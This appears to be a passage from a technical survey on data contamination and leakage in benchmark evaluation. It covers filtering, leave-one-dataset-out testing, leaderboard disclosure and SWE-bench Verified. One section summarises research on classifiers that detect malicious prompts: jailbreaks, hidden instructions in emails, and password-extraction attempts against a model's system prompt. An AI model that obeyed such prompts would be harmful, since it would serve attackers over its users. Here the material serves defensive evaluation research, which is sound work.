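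Removing whole corpora also eliminates overlap that no search would find, such as paraphrases or a house style, and may be the only option if a corpus has no author names or source records. But it discards 9,800 unaffected posts in A, and it protects T only if no remaining corpus contains the same material. *bioLeak* (2026) describes this problem in gene-expression data, where leaving out a whole study does not guarantee independence because other public studies can contain the same samples.

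Developers can use a fixed rule to decide whether to remove a whole training set or only the matching items. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training of a family of open language models, treats a training set as contaminated if it overlaps with more than 2% of the items in any evaluation. The developers removed any training set contaminated with evaluations they had kept unseen until the end. For evaluations they used during development, they did the same unless removing the set significantly hurt the model, in which case they removed only the matching items.

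By this rule, A would count as contaminated because it contains 20% of T. A corpus with 20 of T's posts would pass, and if the model would label 80% of them correctly anyway, training on them could raise its score by at most 0.4 points. Several such corpora could add more together, so it would be better to apply the limit to the combined training data. The exception for useful datasets is riskier. If dropping a dataset lowers a benchmark score, the dataset may have contained rewritten test items that the search missed, and the exception would keep them in the training data.

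### The training side or the test side

Once a researcher has found a match, removing either copy ends the overlap. Removing the training copy leaves the test set intact, so the new score is comparable with earlier scores on the same benchmark, but the model needs retraining and has less data to learn from. Removing the test copy requires no retraining but produces a smaller, different benchmark.

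Yadav and Wilson tried both on the VulRepair data. The table gives the percentage of test functions that each model repaired exactly.

| Copies removed from | Training functions | Test functions | VulRepair | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 4,387 | 1,615 | 8.9 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| Test set | 5,183 | 819 | 13.2 | 8.8 | 9.2 | 9.1 |

They attribute the higher scores in the second row to the larger training set, but 18% more data is a small increase to explain scores that are 48% to 89% higher. The test functions also differ between the rows, and the 796 missing from the second may have been harder than the rest. If the extra training data had made no difference, the VulRepair model would have repaired only about 4.5% of those 796. Scoring the first row's models on the second row's 819 functions would separate the two explanations.

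Changing a test set but keeping its name can also cause confusion between papers. *VulScribeR* (Daneshvar, Nong and colleagues, 2024) removed functions from all three PrimeVul splits if they also appeared in other data used in the study. Its PrimeVul test set has 549 vulnerable functions, compared with 695 in the original, so its results are not directly comparable with other PrimeVul scores.

Filtering may also leave test items that are less typical of real use. *PhreshPhish* (2025) describes a phishing dataset whose builders dropped every test page that was too similar to a training page, because they could not tell which sites criminals had made with the same software kit. This is appropriate for measuring how well a detector handles unfamiliar kinds of phishing site. But if many new sites reuse old kits, the score will understate how well the detector works in practice.

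Removing duplicates from the test set can also give false reassurance. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* warns that people routinely take a score that hardly changes after the removal as evidence that the benchmark was sound. As with the sound-effects recordings, the leaked items may have been harder than the rest, which would hide how much the leak inflated the score.

### Six benchmarks for a Polish safety classifier

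The best way to handle overlapping data can vary between benchmarks within a single project. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) trained a classifier to detect harmful Polish text. Before testing it on six public benchmarks, they searched their training and validation data for the benchmark texts, ignoring differences in capitalization and extra spaces.

| Benchmark | Items | Also in their data | What they did |
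|---|---|---|---|
| PL-Guard | 900 | 899 | Dropped the benchmark |
| PL-Guard, adversarial version | 900 | 765 | Dropped the benchmark |
| KLEJ CBD | 1,000 | 149 | Removed the matches from the test set |
| BAN-PL | 24,000 | 461 | Removed the matches from the test set |
| HateCheck-PL | 3,815 | 0 | Used it in full |
| PolyGuardPrompts-PL | 1,725 | 0 | Used it in full |

The PL-Guard items were in the training pool because the team had added both PL-Guard test splits as ordinary sources. The classifier detected unsafe text in PL-Guard with an F1 of 0.997, which Górski and colleagues attributed to memorisation. Removing the matches would have left one item in PL-Guard and 135 in its adversarial version, where a search for exact copies could have missed altered versions of texts the model had seen.

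The classifier's F1 was 0.671 on the remaining 851 items of KLEJ CBD, a cyberbullying benchmark. Górski and colleagues compare this with about 0.68 for specialised classifiers on the public leaderboard, but the leaderboard uses all 1,000 items. Their comparison with another classifier, Sójka, is fairer because they ran it on the same 851 items, where it scored 0.438.

They acknowledge that their search shows only that no exact copies remain, not that the data are independent. KLEJ CBD comes from a larger corpus, PolEval, which also supplied 38% of the validation data they used to set the classifier's decision thresholds. That validation data could still contain near-duplicates of the remaining test items.

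### Filtering for tests that nobody has chosen yet

The Pile is a large public collection of text for training language models. Its builders removed verbatim copies of their own held-out data but did not filter out other people's benchmarks. *The Pile* (2021) argues that nobody can anticipate every test researchers will use, and that any selection of benchmarks to filter out would become obsolete as benchmarks change, or could hinder the development of new ones.

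This is a good argument against relying on one round of filtering when a corpus is published. It is much weaker for a researcher who is about to train a model and knows which test sets will be used. *The Pile* itself encourages users to remove the overlap for each evaluation, and says this should do no harm because most benchmarks are tiny compared with the corpus.

*Infini-gram* (2024) filtered the reference corpus of a language model that makes predictions by looking up word sequences in that corpus. A leaked test document would be especially helpful to such a model. The filter discarded a document if at least 80% of its 13-token sequences also occurred in the Pile's evaluation data. It removed 19,928 of 52.4 million web documents (about 0.04%) and 1,089 of 2.4 million scientific papers (about 0.05%), a negligible loss of data. However, the rule would keep a long page that quotes a single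 test item.

The researchers also filtered a second corpus, RedPajama. The filter removed 53,195 documents from C4, which comes from the web archive Common Crawl, but none of the 476 million documents listed under Common Crawl itself. This could mean that the filter never ran properly on the Common Crawl part. Readers can spot the discrepancy only because the paper lists the counts for each source.

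More recent developers search for overlap with many benchmarks but remove only some of the matches. *K2-Horizon* removed matches for only 18 of the 208 benchmarks in its search, the ones on which it reports results. For two of these, ARC and GSM8K, it counted only matches with the test split. The Olmo 3 developers removed matches with every split, because they sometimes use a benchmark's training split for evaluation.

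Filtering training data against each evaluation works only for people who can still train the model. Someone who later tests K2-Horizon on one of the other 190 benchmarks can't remove the matches without retraining it. Their only other option is to remove the leaked items from the test set, which requires access to the training data or a list of the matches.

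## Training a separate model for each test set

Every additional test set makes filtering more expensive, because it clashes with different training data. Let $P$ be the pool of available training data and $E_j$ the exclusion list for test set $T_j$. A single model scored on $m$ test sets can train only on

$$P \setminus (E_1 \cup E_2 \cup \dots \cup E_m),$$

whereas a *per-target model*, trained for $T_j$ alone, can train on $P \setminus E_j$.

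Suppose the researcher who tests on T also wants to test on U, a second set of forum posts drawn from corpus D. Corpora A, B and C have no connection with U, and each of the four corpora holds 10,000 posts. If the researcher excludes whole corpora, a single model for both test sets can't train on any of the 40,000 posts. A separate model for T can train on the 10,000 in D, and one for U can train on the 30,000 in A, B and C.

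The saving is smaller if the researcher excludes posts by author. T's authors wrote 4,200 of the posts in A, B and C. If U's authors wrote 2,000 of the posts in D, a single model loses 6,200 posts, while separate models lose 4,200 and 2,000. Two test sets with the same exclusion list can share a model without losing any more posts.

### Twelve tasks built on the same photographs

An early example is *12-in-1* (Lu, Goswami and colleagues, 2019), which trained one model on 12 datasets of images and text. The tasks included answering questions about a photo, finding the photo that fits a caption, and picking out the object that a phrase describes. Many of the datasets reuse the same photos, so a test image for one task is often a training image for another. The table gives the share of each test set's images that occur in the training or validation data of five other tasks.

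| Test images from | COCO captions | VQA 2.0 | GuessWhat | Flickr30k | SNLI-VE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | – | 100% | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| RefCOCO | 100% | 100% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| GuessWhat | 96% | 100% | – | 0% | 0% |
| Flickr30k | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | 98% |
| SNLI-VE | 0% | 0% | 0% | 94% | – |
| VQA 2.0 | 0% | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The overlap is often one-way. For example, all of the COCO test images are in the VQA 2.0 data, but none of the VQA 2.0 test images are in the COCO data.

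Lu and colleagues argue that labels from one task can reveal answers in another, even though the labels differ between tasks. If a training phrase refers to a "blue striped ball" in a photo, a model may more easily answer a test question about the colour of the striped ball in the same photo. Separate output layers do not prevent this kind of leakage.

Lu and colleagues therefore removed every task's test images from all the training and validation sets, leaving the test sets unchanged. This removed about 11% of the training data overall. The share of images lost ranged from none in NLVR², which shares no photos with the other tasks, to almost 23% in RefCOCOg.

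Much of the removed data was harmless for any one test set. SNLI-VE, where a model judges whether a statement fits a photo, shares test images only with Flickr30k. Training a model for SNLI-VE alone would have required removing 937 Flickr30k images. The cleaned mixture also lacked 24,426 images from VQA 2.0, none of which were in the SNLI-VE test set.

### Twelve models from one cleaned base

Lu and colleagues recovered some of the lost data in a final step. They made 12 copies of the model trained on the cleaned mixture and trained each copy further on the full training set of a single task. The table gives the average score over the 12 tasks for this and the other set-ups.

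| Training | Models | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| One task each, full data | 12 | 67.25 |
| One task each, cleaned data | 12 | 67.03 |
| All tasks together, cleaned data | 1 | 69.08 |
| All tasks, then one task each, cleaned data | 12 | 69.55 |
| All tasks, cleaned data, then one task each, full data | 12 | 70.24 |

The last step adds no shared test images, because the base model never trained on any test image in the mixture and no task's training set contains its own test images. However, the detector that supplies the image features was trained on Visual Genome, which shares photos with several of the test sets. The result is a compromise between training one model and training fully separate ones. The copy for SNLI-VE gets back the SNLI-VE images that were removed because of Flickr30k, but not the removed VQA 2.0 images, even though they would not have compromised the SNLI-VE test.

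Using the full data in the last step raised the average score by 0.7 points, but it is unclear how much of this gain came from the extra data. Almost two thirds of it came from the two tasks that match captions to photos. The score on one of them, Flickr30k, rose by 2.8 points, although the full data restored only 3% of its training examples. The score on Visual7W rose by 0.3 points, although the paper lists the same number of training examples for it before and after cleaning.

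Lu and colleagues did not train a multi-task model on the uncleaned mixture, so their results can't show how much the shared images would have inflated the scores. The first two rows of the table, which compare full and cleaned data, don't show this either, because a model trained on one task is trained on no test images in either case. The difference of 0.2 points between them reflects only the loss of training data.

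### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

*Leave-one-dataset-out* (LODO) testing is a stricter design that also uses a separate model for each test set. For datasets $D_1, \dots, D_K$, the researcher trains a model $f_{-i}$ on all the datasets except $D_i$ and computes

$$\mathrm{LODO}_i = M\big(f_{-i},\, D_i\big),$$

where $M$ is the metric. Repeating this for each dataset gives $K$ models and $K$ scores.

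A model trained for one test set can still use that benchmark's own training split, provided the split is free of leakage. Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation also holds out that split, so the score measures performance on a dataset not used in training at all.

But LODO does not remove test material that also occurs in the other datasets. If a researcher holds out the benchmark that contains T and trains on A to D, the 200 copies in A are still in the training data. To remove them, the researcher can hold out $D_i$ and also apply its exclusion list to the remaining datasets.

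### Malicious prompts under LODO

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used LODO to test classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models. These prompts include requests for harmful content, attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules, instructions hidden in material the model has to process, such as an email, and attempts to extract confidential information. Fomin combined 18 public datasets totaling about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious.

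The main classifier was a logistic regression that took as input the activations of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads a prompt. Fomin used the AUC to measure how well the classifier ranked malicious prompts above benign ones.

In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the prompts into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. So when part of a dataset is in the test data, most of that dataset is in the training data. The AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 under LODO. With activations from three other language models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points on a 100-point scale.

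Six of the datasets have an official test split, so the two training setups can be compared on each. The table gives the classifier's accuracy when it trained on other prompts from the same dataset and when Fomin held out that dataset entirely.

| Dataset | Same dataset in training | Whole dataset held out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 points |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 points |
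| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 points |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 points |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 points |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 points |

The two accuracies for each dataset come from different sets of prompts, so the gaps between them are approximate. The gap for Deepset could easily be due to chance, since its test split has only 116 prompts. The gaps of 16 to 25 points on test splits of 4,000 prompts or more are too large to be due to chance.

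Fomin's explanation is that a classifier can learn to recognise the dataset. After Fomin merged two of the 18 datasets, six of the resulting 17 contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones. In those 11, the dataset determines the label. Enron, for example, consists of ordinary company emails, so a classifier could learn that anything formatted like them is harmless. A separate classifier trained to identify the source dataset was right 89.1% of the time using the same activations as the main classifier, and 96.6% of the time using a different set of features derived from the activations.

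A classifier may be able to recognise a dataset without relying on this to detect attacks. Fomin identified 14 features that looked like dataset-specific shortcuts, but removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, perhaps because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Single-class datasets can't explain the whole gap either, because cross-validation still gave an accuracy 12.5 points higher than LODO on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

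Fomin also tried seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on the source of its data, such as giving more weight to small datasets. None came close to closing the gap. The best raised average accuracy under LODO by 0.7 points and the worst lowered it by 1.75.

### Holding out related datasets together

Holding out one dataset does little to prevent leakage if a very similar dataset stays in training. Fomin merged two datasets, Mosscap and Gandalf, which are collections of attempts to make a model reveal a password. Every conversation in both begins with the same system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. If Fomin had held out only Gandalf, which has just 114 prompts, the classifier would have trained on 10,000 Mosscap prompts with the same opening text, all labelled malicious.

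Datasets can also be related without sharing any text. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of direct requests for harmful content. When Fomin held them out one at a time, the classifier detected 71.1% of their prompts. (The figure is 67% to 70% in other tables in the paper.) When Fomin held out both together, the classifier detected 44.6%. The effect was much smaller for three other groups of related datasets, where the same test lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.7 points.

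The fall to 44.6% doesn't show that leakage inflated the higher figure. Fomin found no malicious prompts duplicated across datasets. Removing both datasets took away the classifier's main source of direct harmful requests, so it is unsurprising that it missed more of them. The lower figure is the right one for a claim about *unfamiliar kinds* of malicious prompt. Keeping one of the two datasets in training is fair for a claim about a new collection of direct requests, unless the two turn out to share a source.

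Mosscap and Gandalf need to be held out together for either claim, because a new attack won't come with the system prompt they share. The same applies to re-uploads, translations and datasets built from the same raw material. The ancestry checks described earlier can identify such families, and each family should be held out as one dataset.

Duplicates between datasets need the same care, because LODO doesn't eliminate the leakage they cause. When a researcher holds out one of two datasets that share a prompt, the copy in the other stays in training. Fomin reports that 10.5% of prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign, but incorrectly writes that LODO eliminates this leakage. The effect here is probably small, since the classifier was already right on 92% to 99.6% of prompts in four of the five benign datasets.

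### How much of the gap is leakage

An obvious objection to LODO is that it removes legitimate knowledge along with the leakage. A model that has never seen a dataset also lacks examples of its subject, its style and its labelling rules. Let $S_{\text{CV}}$ be the score under cross-validation, $S_{\text{LODO}}$ the score under LODO, and $S^*$ the score of a model that has the legitimate knowledge but none of the overlap. If all three use the same metric and test items, then

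$$S_{\text{CV}} - S_{\text{LODO}} = \underbrace{(S_{\text{CV}} - S^*)}_{\text{inflation}} + \underbrace{(S^* - S_{\text{LODO}})}_{\text{lost knowledge}}.$$

Fomin measured only the sum. To estimate $S^*$, a researcher would have to replace the held-out dataset with new training data on the same subject, labelled by the same rules but without the overlap. For T, if the claim is about new authors on the same forum, the new data would be other posts from that forum by people who wrote nothing in T.

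The objection is strong when datasets have different labelling rules. If a prompt is labelled malicious in one dataset but would be harmless under the rules of the other 16, a classifier trained on those 16 will get it wrong even if it has learned to recognise attacks in general. Such differences could explain some of the 25-point gap for Jayavibhav.

Part of the gap may also come from the way Fomin calculated the AUC. A dataset with only one class has no AUC of its own, so Fomin pooled the scores from all 17 classifiers, each trained on different data, and computed a single AUC. Holding out Mosscap, which is all malicious, leaves training data that is about 41% malicious, while holding out Enron, which is all benign, leaves about 52%. Classifiers that ignored the prompt and always output the malicious share of their training data would therefore score every Mosscap prompt below every Enron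 prompt, which would lower the pooled AUC.

This bias is well known from ordinary cross-validation. In *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024), models trained on random data consistently had an AUC below the expected 0.5 when tested on one held-out item at a time. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) notes that calculating an AUC for each fold and averaging the results avoids the problem, but an AUC can't be calculated for a fold with only one class. Fomin's classifier gives both classes equal weight in training, which should remove the simplest form of the bias. But the classifiers may still use different scales, and Fomin reports that the best cut-off between malicious and benign varied widely from one held-out dataset to the next.

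An example from forecasting shows why the choice of comparison matters. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes a benchmark that accidentally included three datasets on which some of the tested models had trained. On those three, these models' errors were reported as 47% to 184% lower than those of the best models without that training, compared with 0.3% to 14% lower on other datasets. The percentages presumably use the smaller error as the base, since an error can't fall by more than 100%. The rival models hadn't trained on any part of the dataset in question, so the larger advantage reflects both leakage and knowledge of the subject.

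Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, came closer to separating the two. They tested Chronos, a family of forecasting models, on rainfall records from American gauges. They compared records that were in the Chronos training data with records that were not, but that came from the same national network and covered the same years. The models could apply what they had learned about American weather to both groups, so the comparison isolates the effect of having trained on a gauge's own record.

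The models did slightly worse on the gauges they had trained on than on those they had not. After adjusting for a difference in difficulty, Yang and colleagues estimated that training on a gauge's record lowered a model's loss by at most 5.2%, or 5.7% if they allowed for nearby gauges recording the same storms. They warn that the result covers one kind of data and one family of models. Although no model could have trained on recent rainfall, they decided against using it as the clean comparison because it was easier to forecast, by about twice the difference between the two groups of gauges.

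Whether the objection matters depends on the claim. LODO is the more relevant test if a company wants to detect malicious prompts from sources that no public dataset covers. The classifier won't have examples from those sources, and cross-validation overestimates its performance whatever the cause. But an 8.4-point gap doesn't measure leakage, and the LODO score may be too low for a system that will keep receiving data like its training data.

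LODO can also overestimate performance on new sources. Fomin points out that if the datasets were built by similar methods, LODO will understate how much performance drops in real use. Choosing a model by its LODO scores also inflates the estimate. For three of the four language models, Fomin reports results for the layer of activations that did best under LODO, so those scores are probably slightly too high. Choosing the layer using only the training datasets in each round would avoid this.

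### Cost and comparability

LODO needs $K$ training runs for $K$ datasets. Each run takes minutes for Fomin's logistic regression. Lu and colleagues trained their multi-task model for five days on eight graphics processors, so twelve runs, one for each exclusion list, would have taken about 60 days on the same machine. They avoided most of that training time by tuning copies of one cleaned model.

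Test sets with the same exclusion list can share one model. In the 12-in-1 mixture, the test images of VQA 2.0, GQA and NLVR² do not appear in any other task's training data. A single model trained on the full, uncleaned mixture could therefore have provided clean scores for all three.

When each test set has its own model, each score can still be compared with earlier scores on that test set, but the average over several test sets no longer describes any one model. Lu and colleagues' 12 tuned models average 70.24 and have about 3 billion parameters in total. The single model for all 12 tasks averages 69.08 and has 270 million parameters.

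Scores on different test sets are also harder to compare. If the per-target model for T scores 80% and the one for U scores 85%, U may be easier, or its model may have had more training data left after exclusion. Reporting the size of each training set next to the score lets readers check whether the amount of data differed.

### The released model is often not the one tested

After testing several models, a team usually wants to release one. It often trains this final model on all the data, since it no longer needs to hold any out. The leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) scores then measure the training method, applied to slightly less data, and nobody has tested the final model itself on unseen data.

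The final model may well be better than the ones tested, because it has learned from more data, but this isn't guaranteed. When Fomin held out a collection of attacks hidden in emails together with its related datasets, instead of on its own, accuracy on it rose by 9.9 points, so training on the related data had made the classifier worse at that task.

A single model trained on a mixture cleaned for every test set avoids this problem. Lu and colleagues could release the same model they scored on all 12 tasks. A team that trains a separate model for each test set can release all the tested versions, or release a final model and test it on data collected afterwards. Fomin published the code but not the trained classifiers, so others can repeat the procedure but can't examine the classifiers behind the reported scores.

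A released model can also cause leakage later. Suppose the researcher reports a clean score on T from a model trained only on D, then releases a version trained on A through D. Anyone who tests the released version on T will get a contaminated score, and will know this only if the release lists its training data.

### Marking overlap on leaderboards

Maintainers of public leaderboards regularly face this problem because they can't retrain the released models they score. Occasionally, a model is retrained for a benchmark. Yang and colleagues describe how the builders of GIFT-Eval, a forecasting benchmark, retrained the model Moirai without the benchmark's training splits. The original version did better on most of the affected datasets. More often, maintainers apply the exclusion list to the results, marking or leaving out scores on data that a model has trained on.

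The best-known example is MTEB, a benchmark for models that turn text into embeddings. Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, describe its zero-shot score,

$$z = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{train}}}{n_{\text{total}}},$$

where $n_{\text{total}}$ is the number of datasets in the benchmark and $n_{\text{train}}$ the number on which the model has trained. A model that trained on 2 of 40 datasets would score 95%, which is also the figure for the embedding model e5-mistral-7b-instruct on the English benchmark. The score is a rough guide, since it doesn't depend on how many examples the model saw or whether they resembled the test items. It also counts training on a benchmark's training split as overlap, even if that split is clean, because the aim is to measure performance on unfamiliar data.

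At first, the MTEB leaderboard showed only models with a score of 100% or with unknown training data. Users objected that this hid strong models whose developers had listed their training data, while models with undisclosed data stayed visible. The maintainers dropped the filter and now display the information next to the results.

MTEB also records overlap for each pair of model and dataset, which is closer to a per-target exclusion list. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) used these records to look for signs of memorisation. It altered the texts in MTEB datasets and measured how far scores fell. If models had memorised the original texts, their scores should have fallen further on datasets they had trained on. On the English datasets, the average fall was 0.49 points smaller for datasets the models had trained on than for the others. However, the records cover only known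 overlap and were missing for 19 of the 209 English pairs.

Forecasting benchmarks use similar declarations. Contributors to GIFT-Eval declare whether their model has trained on test data, and *Don't Learn the Shape* (2026) left out two models whose developers had answered yes. Excluding a whole model is simple, but it also discards the model's results on unaffected datasets. In *fev-bench*, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) instead ask for a declaration for each pair of model and task. *TS-ICL* (2026) used the resulting leakage rates to choose which models to compare. It included, for example, one model with a rate of 0% and another with 1%, and left out those with substantial overlap.

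If each model's average covers only the tasks it hasn't trained on, different models are averaged over different tasks, and one may look better because its hardest tasks are missing. fev-bench keeps all 100 tasks for every model by imputing results for the tasks that model has trained on. Every average then covers the same tasks, but part of a model's average may be an assumption about how it would have done without that training.

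The fev-bench rule also misses some overlap, because contributors must declare a dataset only if the model trained on it at the same frequency. A model that trained on hourly electricity use therefore counts as clean for a test on daily use from the same meters, even though the daily totals are sums of the hourly values. By the definitions used here, the two datasets share a source, and this may also be a case of direct descent.

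All these systems depend on developers knowing and disclosing what they trained on. Shchur and colleagues consider self-reporting the only practical option for a public benchmark, because detecting training data from a model's behaviour remains unreliable. *Introducing RTEB* (2025), in which MTEB's maintainers announce a new benchmark for search, describes an alternative that combines public datasets with private ones only the maintainers can use. A large drop in a model's score from the public to the private sets is meant to reveal overfitting. Some models do show such a drop, but the private sets could be harder. A model may also have seen the contents of the private sets in training, since one consists of published French court decisions and another reuses TAT-QA, a public set of questions about financial reports.

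## Overlap inherited from a pretrained model

Most researchers who train on several datasets fine-tune a language model or embedding model that another team has pretrained on a large body of text. If that model has learned from the test items, leakage can affect the score even when the fine-tuning corpora don't overlap with the test set.

### What filtering and per-target models leave untouched

Let $B$ be all the data that the base model's developers trained it on. With $P$ as the pool of fine-tuning data and $E_j$ as the exclusion list for test set $T_j$, a per-target model has learned from

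$$B \cup (P \setminus E_j).$$

The exclusion list changes only the second part. Every model fine-tuned from the same base inherits the same overlap between $B$ and $T_j$, including the models in a leave-one-dataset-out test. Fomin's classifiers, for example, all used the activations of an existing language model. Holding out a dataset kept its prompts out of the classifier's training, but did not affect whether the language model had already trained on them.

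| Where the overlap is | Do filtering and per-target models control it? |
|---|---|
| Copies of test items in an external corpus | Yes, if the search finds them |
| Work by the test authors in an external corpus | Yes, if the authors are known |
| Test items in the base model's pretraining text | No |
| Labelled test items in the base model's later training stages | No |
| Rewritten test items in the base model's synthetic data, as with the GPQA questions in Soofi S | No |

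As with other overlap, the harm depends partly on whether $B$ contained the answers. T's posts were public, so a language model may well have trained on them, but the labels T's annotators gave them are in the benchmark's own files, not on the forum pages. For some benchmarks, the source material itself contains the answers. For example, a news article contains the name missing from a test sentence, and a public code repository contains the fix for a reported bug.

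If two methods start from the same pretrained model, inherited overlap can raise both scores, so the difference between them is usually more reliable than either score alone. But the overlap may not raise both equally. In the experiment by Hernández López and colleagues, leaked pretraining data in most cases helped LoRA more than full fine-tuning, so a comparison of those two methods could be unfair even when both start from the same model.

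### Papers that an embedding model had already seen

In an early case, *MultiSChuBERT* (Maillette de Buy Wenniger, van Dongen and Schomaker, 2023) used pretrained embedding models to predict how often a scientific paper will be cited, as a rough proxy for its quality. The text-only version splits a paper into chunks, embeds each chunk, and learns to predict the logarithm of the citation count from the embeddings. Of the five embedding models tried, the best results came from SPECTER2, which had been trained on scientific papers and the citations between them.

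SPECTER2 was also the only one of the four science-specific models with an exact list of its training data. A comparison of titles showed that its developers had used 622 of the 1,548 test papers (40.2%) to train or validate it. The other three may have had similar overlap, but the researchers could not check them the same way.

They removed the overlapping papers, first from the test set alone and then from the training and validation data as well. The table compares SPECTER2 with BERT, which had trained only on books and Wikipedia. (Some of the paper's tables swap two column headings. The errors below are the ones that agree with its $R^2$ values.)

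| Data | $R^2$, BERT | $R^2$, SPECTER2 | Mean squared error, BERT | Mean squared error, SPECTER2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 0.432 | 0.474 | 0.929 | 0.860 |
| Test set filtered | 0.267 | 0.319 | 0.766 | 0.711 |
| All three sets filtered | 0.305 | 0.333 | 0.726 | 0.697 |

Removing the overlapping papers from the test set lowered $R^2$ by 0.155 for SPECTER2 and by 0.165 for BERT, which had seen none of the papers, so leakage need not explain SPECTER2's drop. The remaining papers have fewer citations, and their citation counts vary less. Because $R^2$ measures error relative to that variation, it fell even though both models' absolute errors became smaller.

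A better check is to compare SPECTER2's advantage over BERT before and after the test set was filtered. In the text-only model, SPECTER2's squared error was about 7% lower than BERT's both times. In a version that also uses page images, the advantage shrank from 9% to 5%. An overlap of 40% may therefore have inflated SPECTER2's score slightly or not at all, and SPECTER2 still outperformed BERT without it.

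### Fifty news questions with copies and fifty without

*Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2022) looked for benchmark texts in RealNews, the collection of news articles mentioned earlier. One benchmark, ReCoRD, gives a model a passage from a news story and a further sentence with a name missing. An embedding search found near-duplicates for 519 of ReCoRD's 7,132 distinct texts, while hashing found them for two. Many of the matches were longer versions of the same story that included the test sentence with the name filled in.

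The researchers then gave GPT-3 100 of the questions. It answered 84% of the 50 with near-duplicates correctly and 70% of the 50 without.

That is 42 correct answers against 35. The 95% interval for the 14-point gap runs from about −2 to +30 points, so the result is compatible with no effect. A good chance of detecting a true gap of that size would require about 140 questions in each group, and the 519 matches would have allowed that many. Even a precisely estimated gap would not measure inflation, because the two groups may differ in difficulty. It is also unclear which of the articles GPT-3 had seen, because its developers had tried to remove training texts that shared a 13-gram with a test item.

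Silcock and colleagues call their result "suggestive evidence", which seems right. If the gap were real and entirely due to leakage, it would raise the overall benchmark score by only about one point, because about 7% of the texts had a match.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug-fixing tasks that became a standard measure of progress in AI coding. For each task, a model receives a bug report and the code as it stood before the fix, and hidden tests from the original project check its solution. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination and flawed tests as the reasons.

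The first signs of contamination came from GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that is not explicitly requested in the task description. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the project, Django, had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. Because GPT-5 had the reference solution, another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much. Each of the three models it questioned reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks.

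The published examples vary in strength. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced the correct change to a rule for checking user names, and that change would be hard to guess. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code that a fix had deleted. Those lines were in earlier public versions of the project, so they could have been in the model's training data even if the fix and the benchmark were not.

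This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the answers. But OpenAI does not say how many tasks each model recalled or how many points exposure added, so its conclusion that score gains increasingly reflect exposure goes beyond the evidence it published.

The flawed tests are a separate problem, and by themselves they make scores too low. OpenAI had engineers review 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because its model o3 did not solve them consistently. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 tasks, which is 59.4% of those reviewed and 16.4% of the benchmark. Because of how the tasks were chosen, the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that the description never gives. In 18.8%, they checked for behaviour the description did not mention.

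A model that has memorised the original code may reproduce a name the task never states, and so pass a test that a correct independent solution would fail. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) measured such hidden requirements in another coding benchmark, SWE-Milestone. Parts of the code whose tests depended on an unstated name or file path failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without this dependence. These tests favoured agents that reproduced the original names, but removing the tests left the overall ranking largely unchanged.

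OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken. The company withdrew its recommendation, as Ganhotra (2026) recounts in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. It did so because of the flawed tasks, so the withdrawal is not evidence of further contamination. SWE-bench Verified remains in use. Epoch AI, an independent research group, labels it "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, but still describes there how the group runs it.

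### Looking for exposure without the training data

Searching directly for test items requires the base model's training data, which developers rarely publish. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2025) reviews 50 papers on detecting contamination and identifies eight assumptions behind the methods that do not need this data. The table groups the main methods.

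| What the researcher does | What exposure should look like | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Measures how probable the model finds a test item | Unusually high probability | Simple or common text also scores high |
| Compares the item with an altered copy, for instance one with synonyms | The original is much more probable | Rare synonyms lower the probability anyway |
| Compares the model with one that has not seen the item | Only the exposed model finds it probable | The two models may differ for other reasons |
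| Gives the start of an item, or hides a name in it | The model supplies the missing text | Models often fail to recall text they saw only once |
| Samples several answers | The answers hardly vary | Multiple-choice answers vary little in any case |
| Asks for items by dataset name and split | The model reproduces real items | Training may have separated the text from its name |
| Changes the numbers or reorders the options | The score falls sharply | The changed items may be harder |

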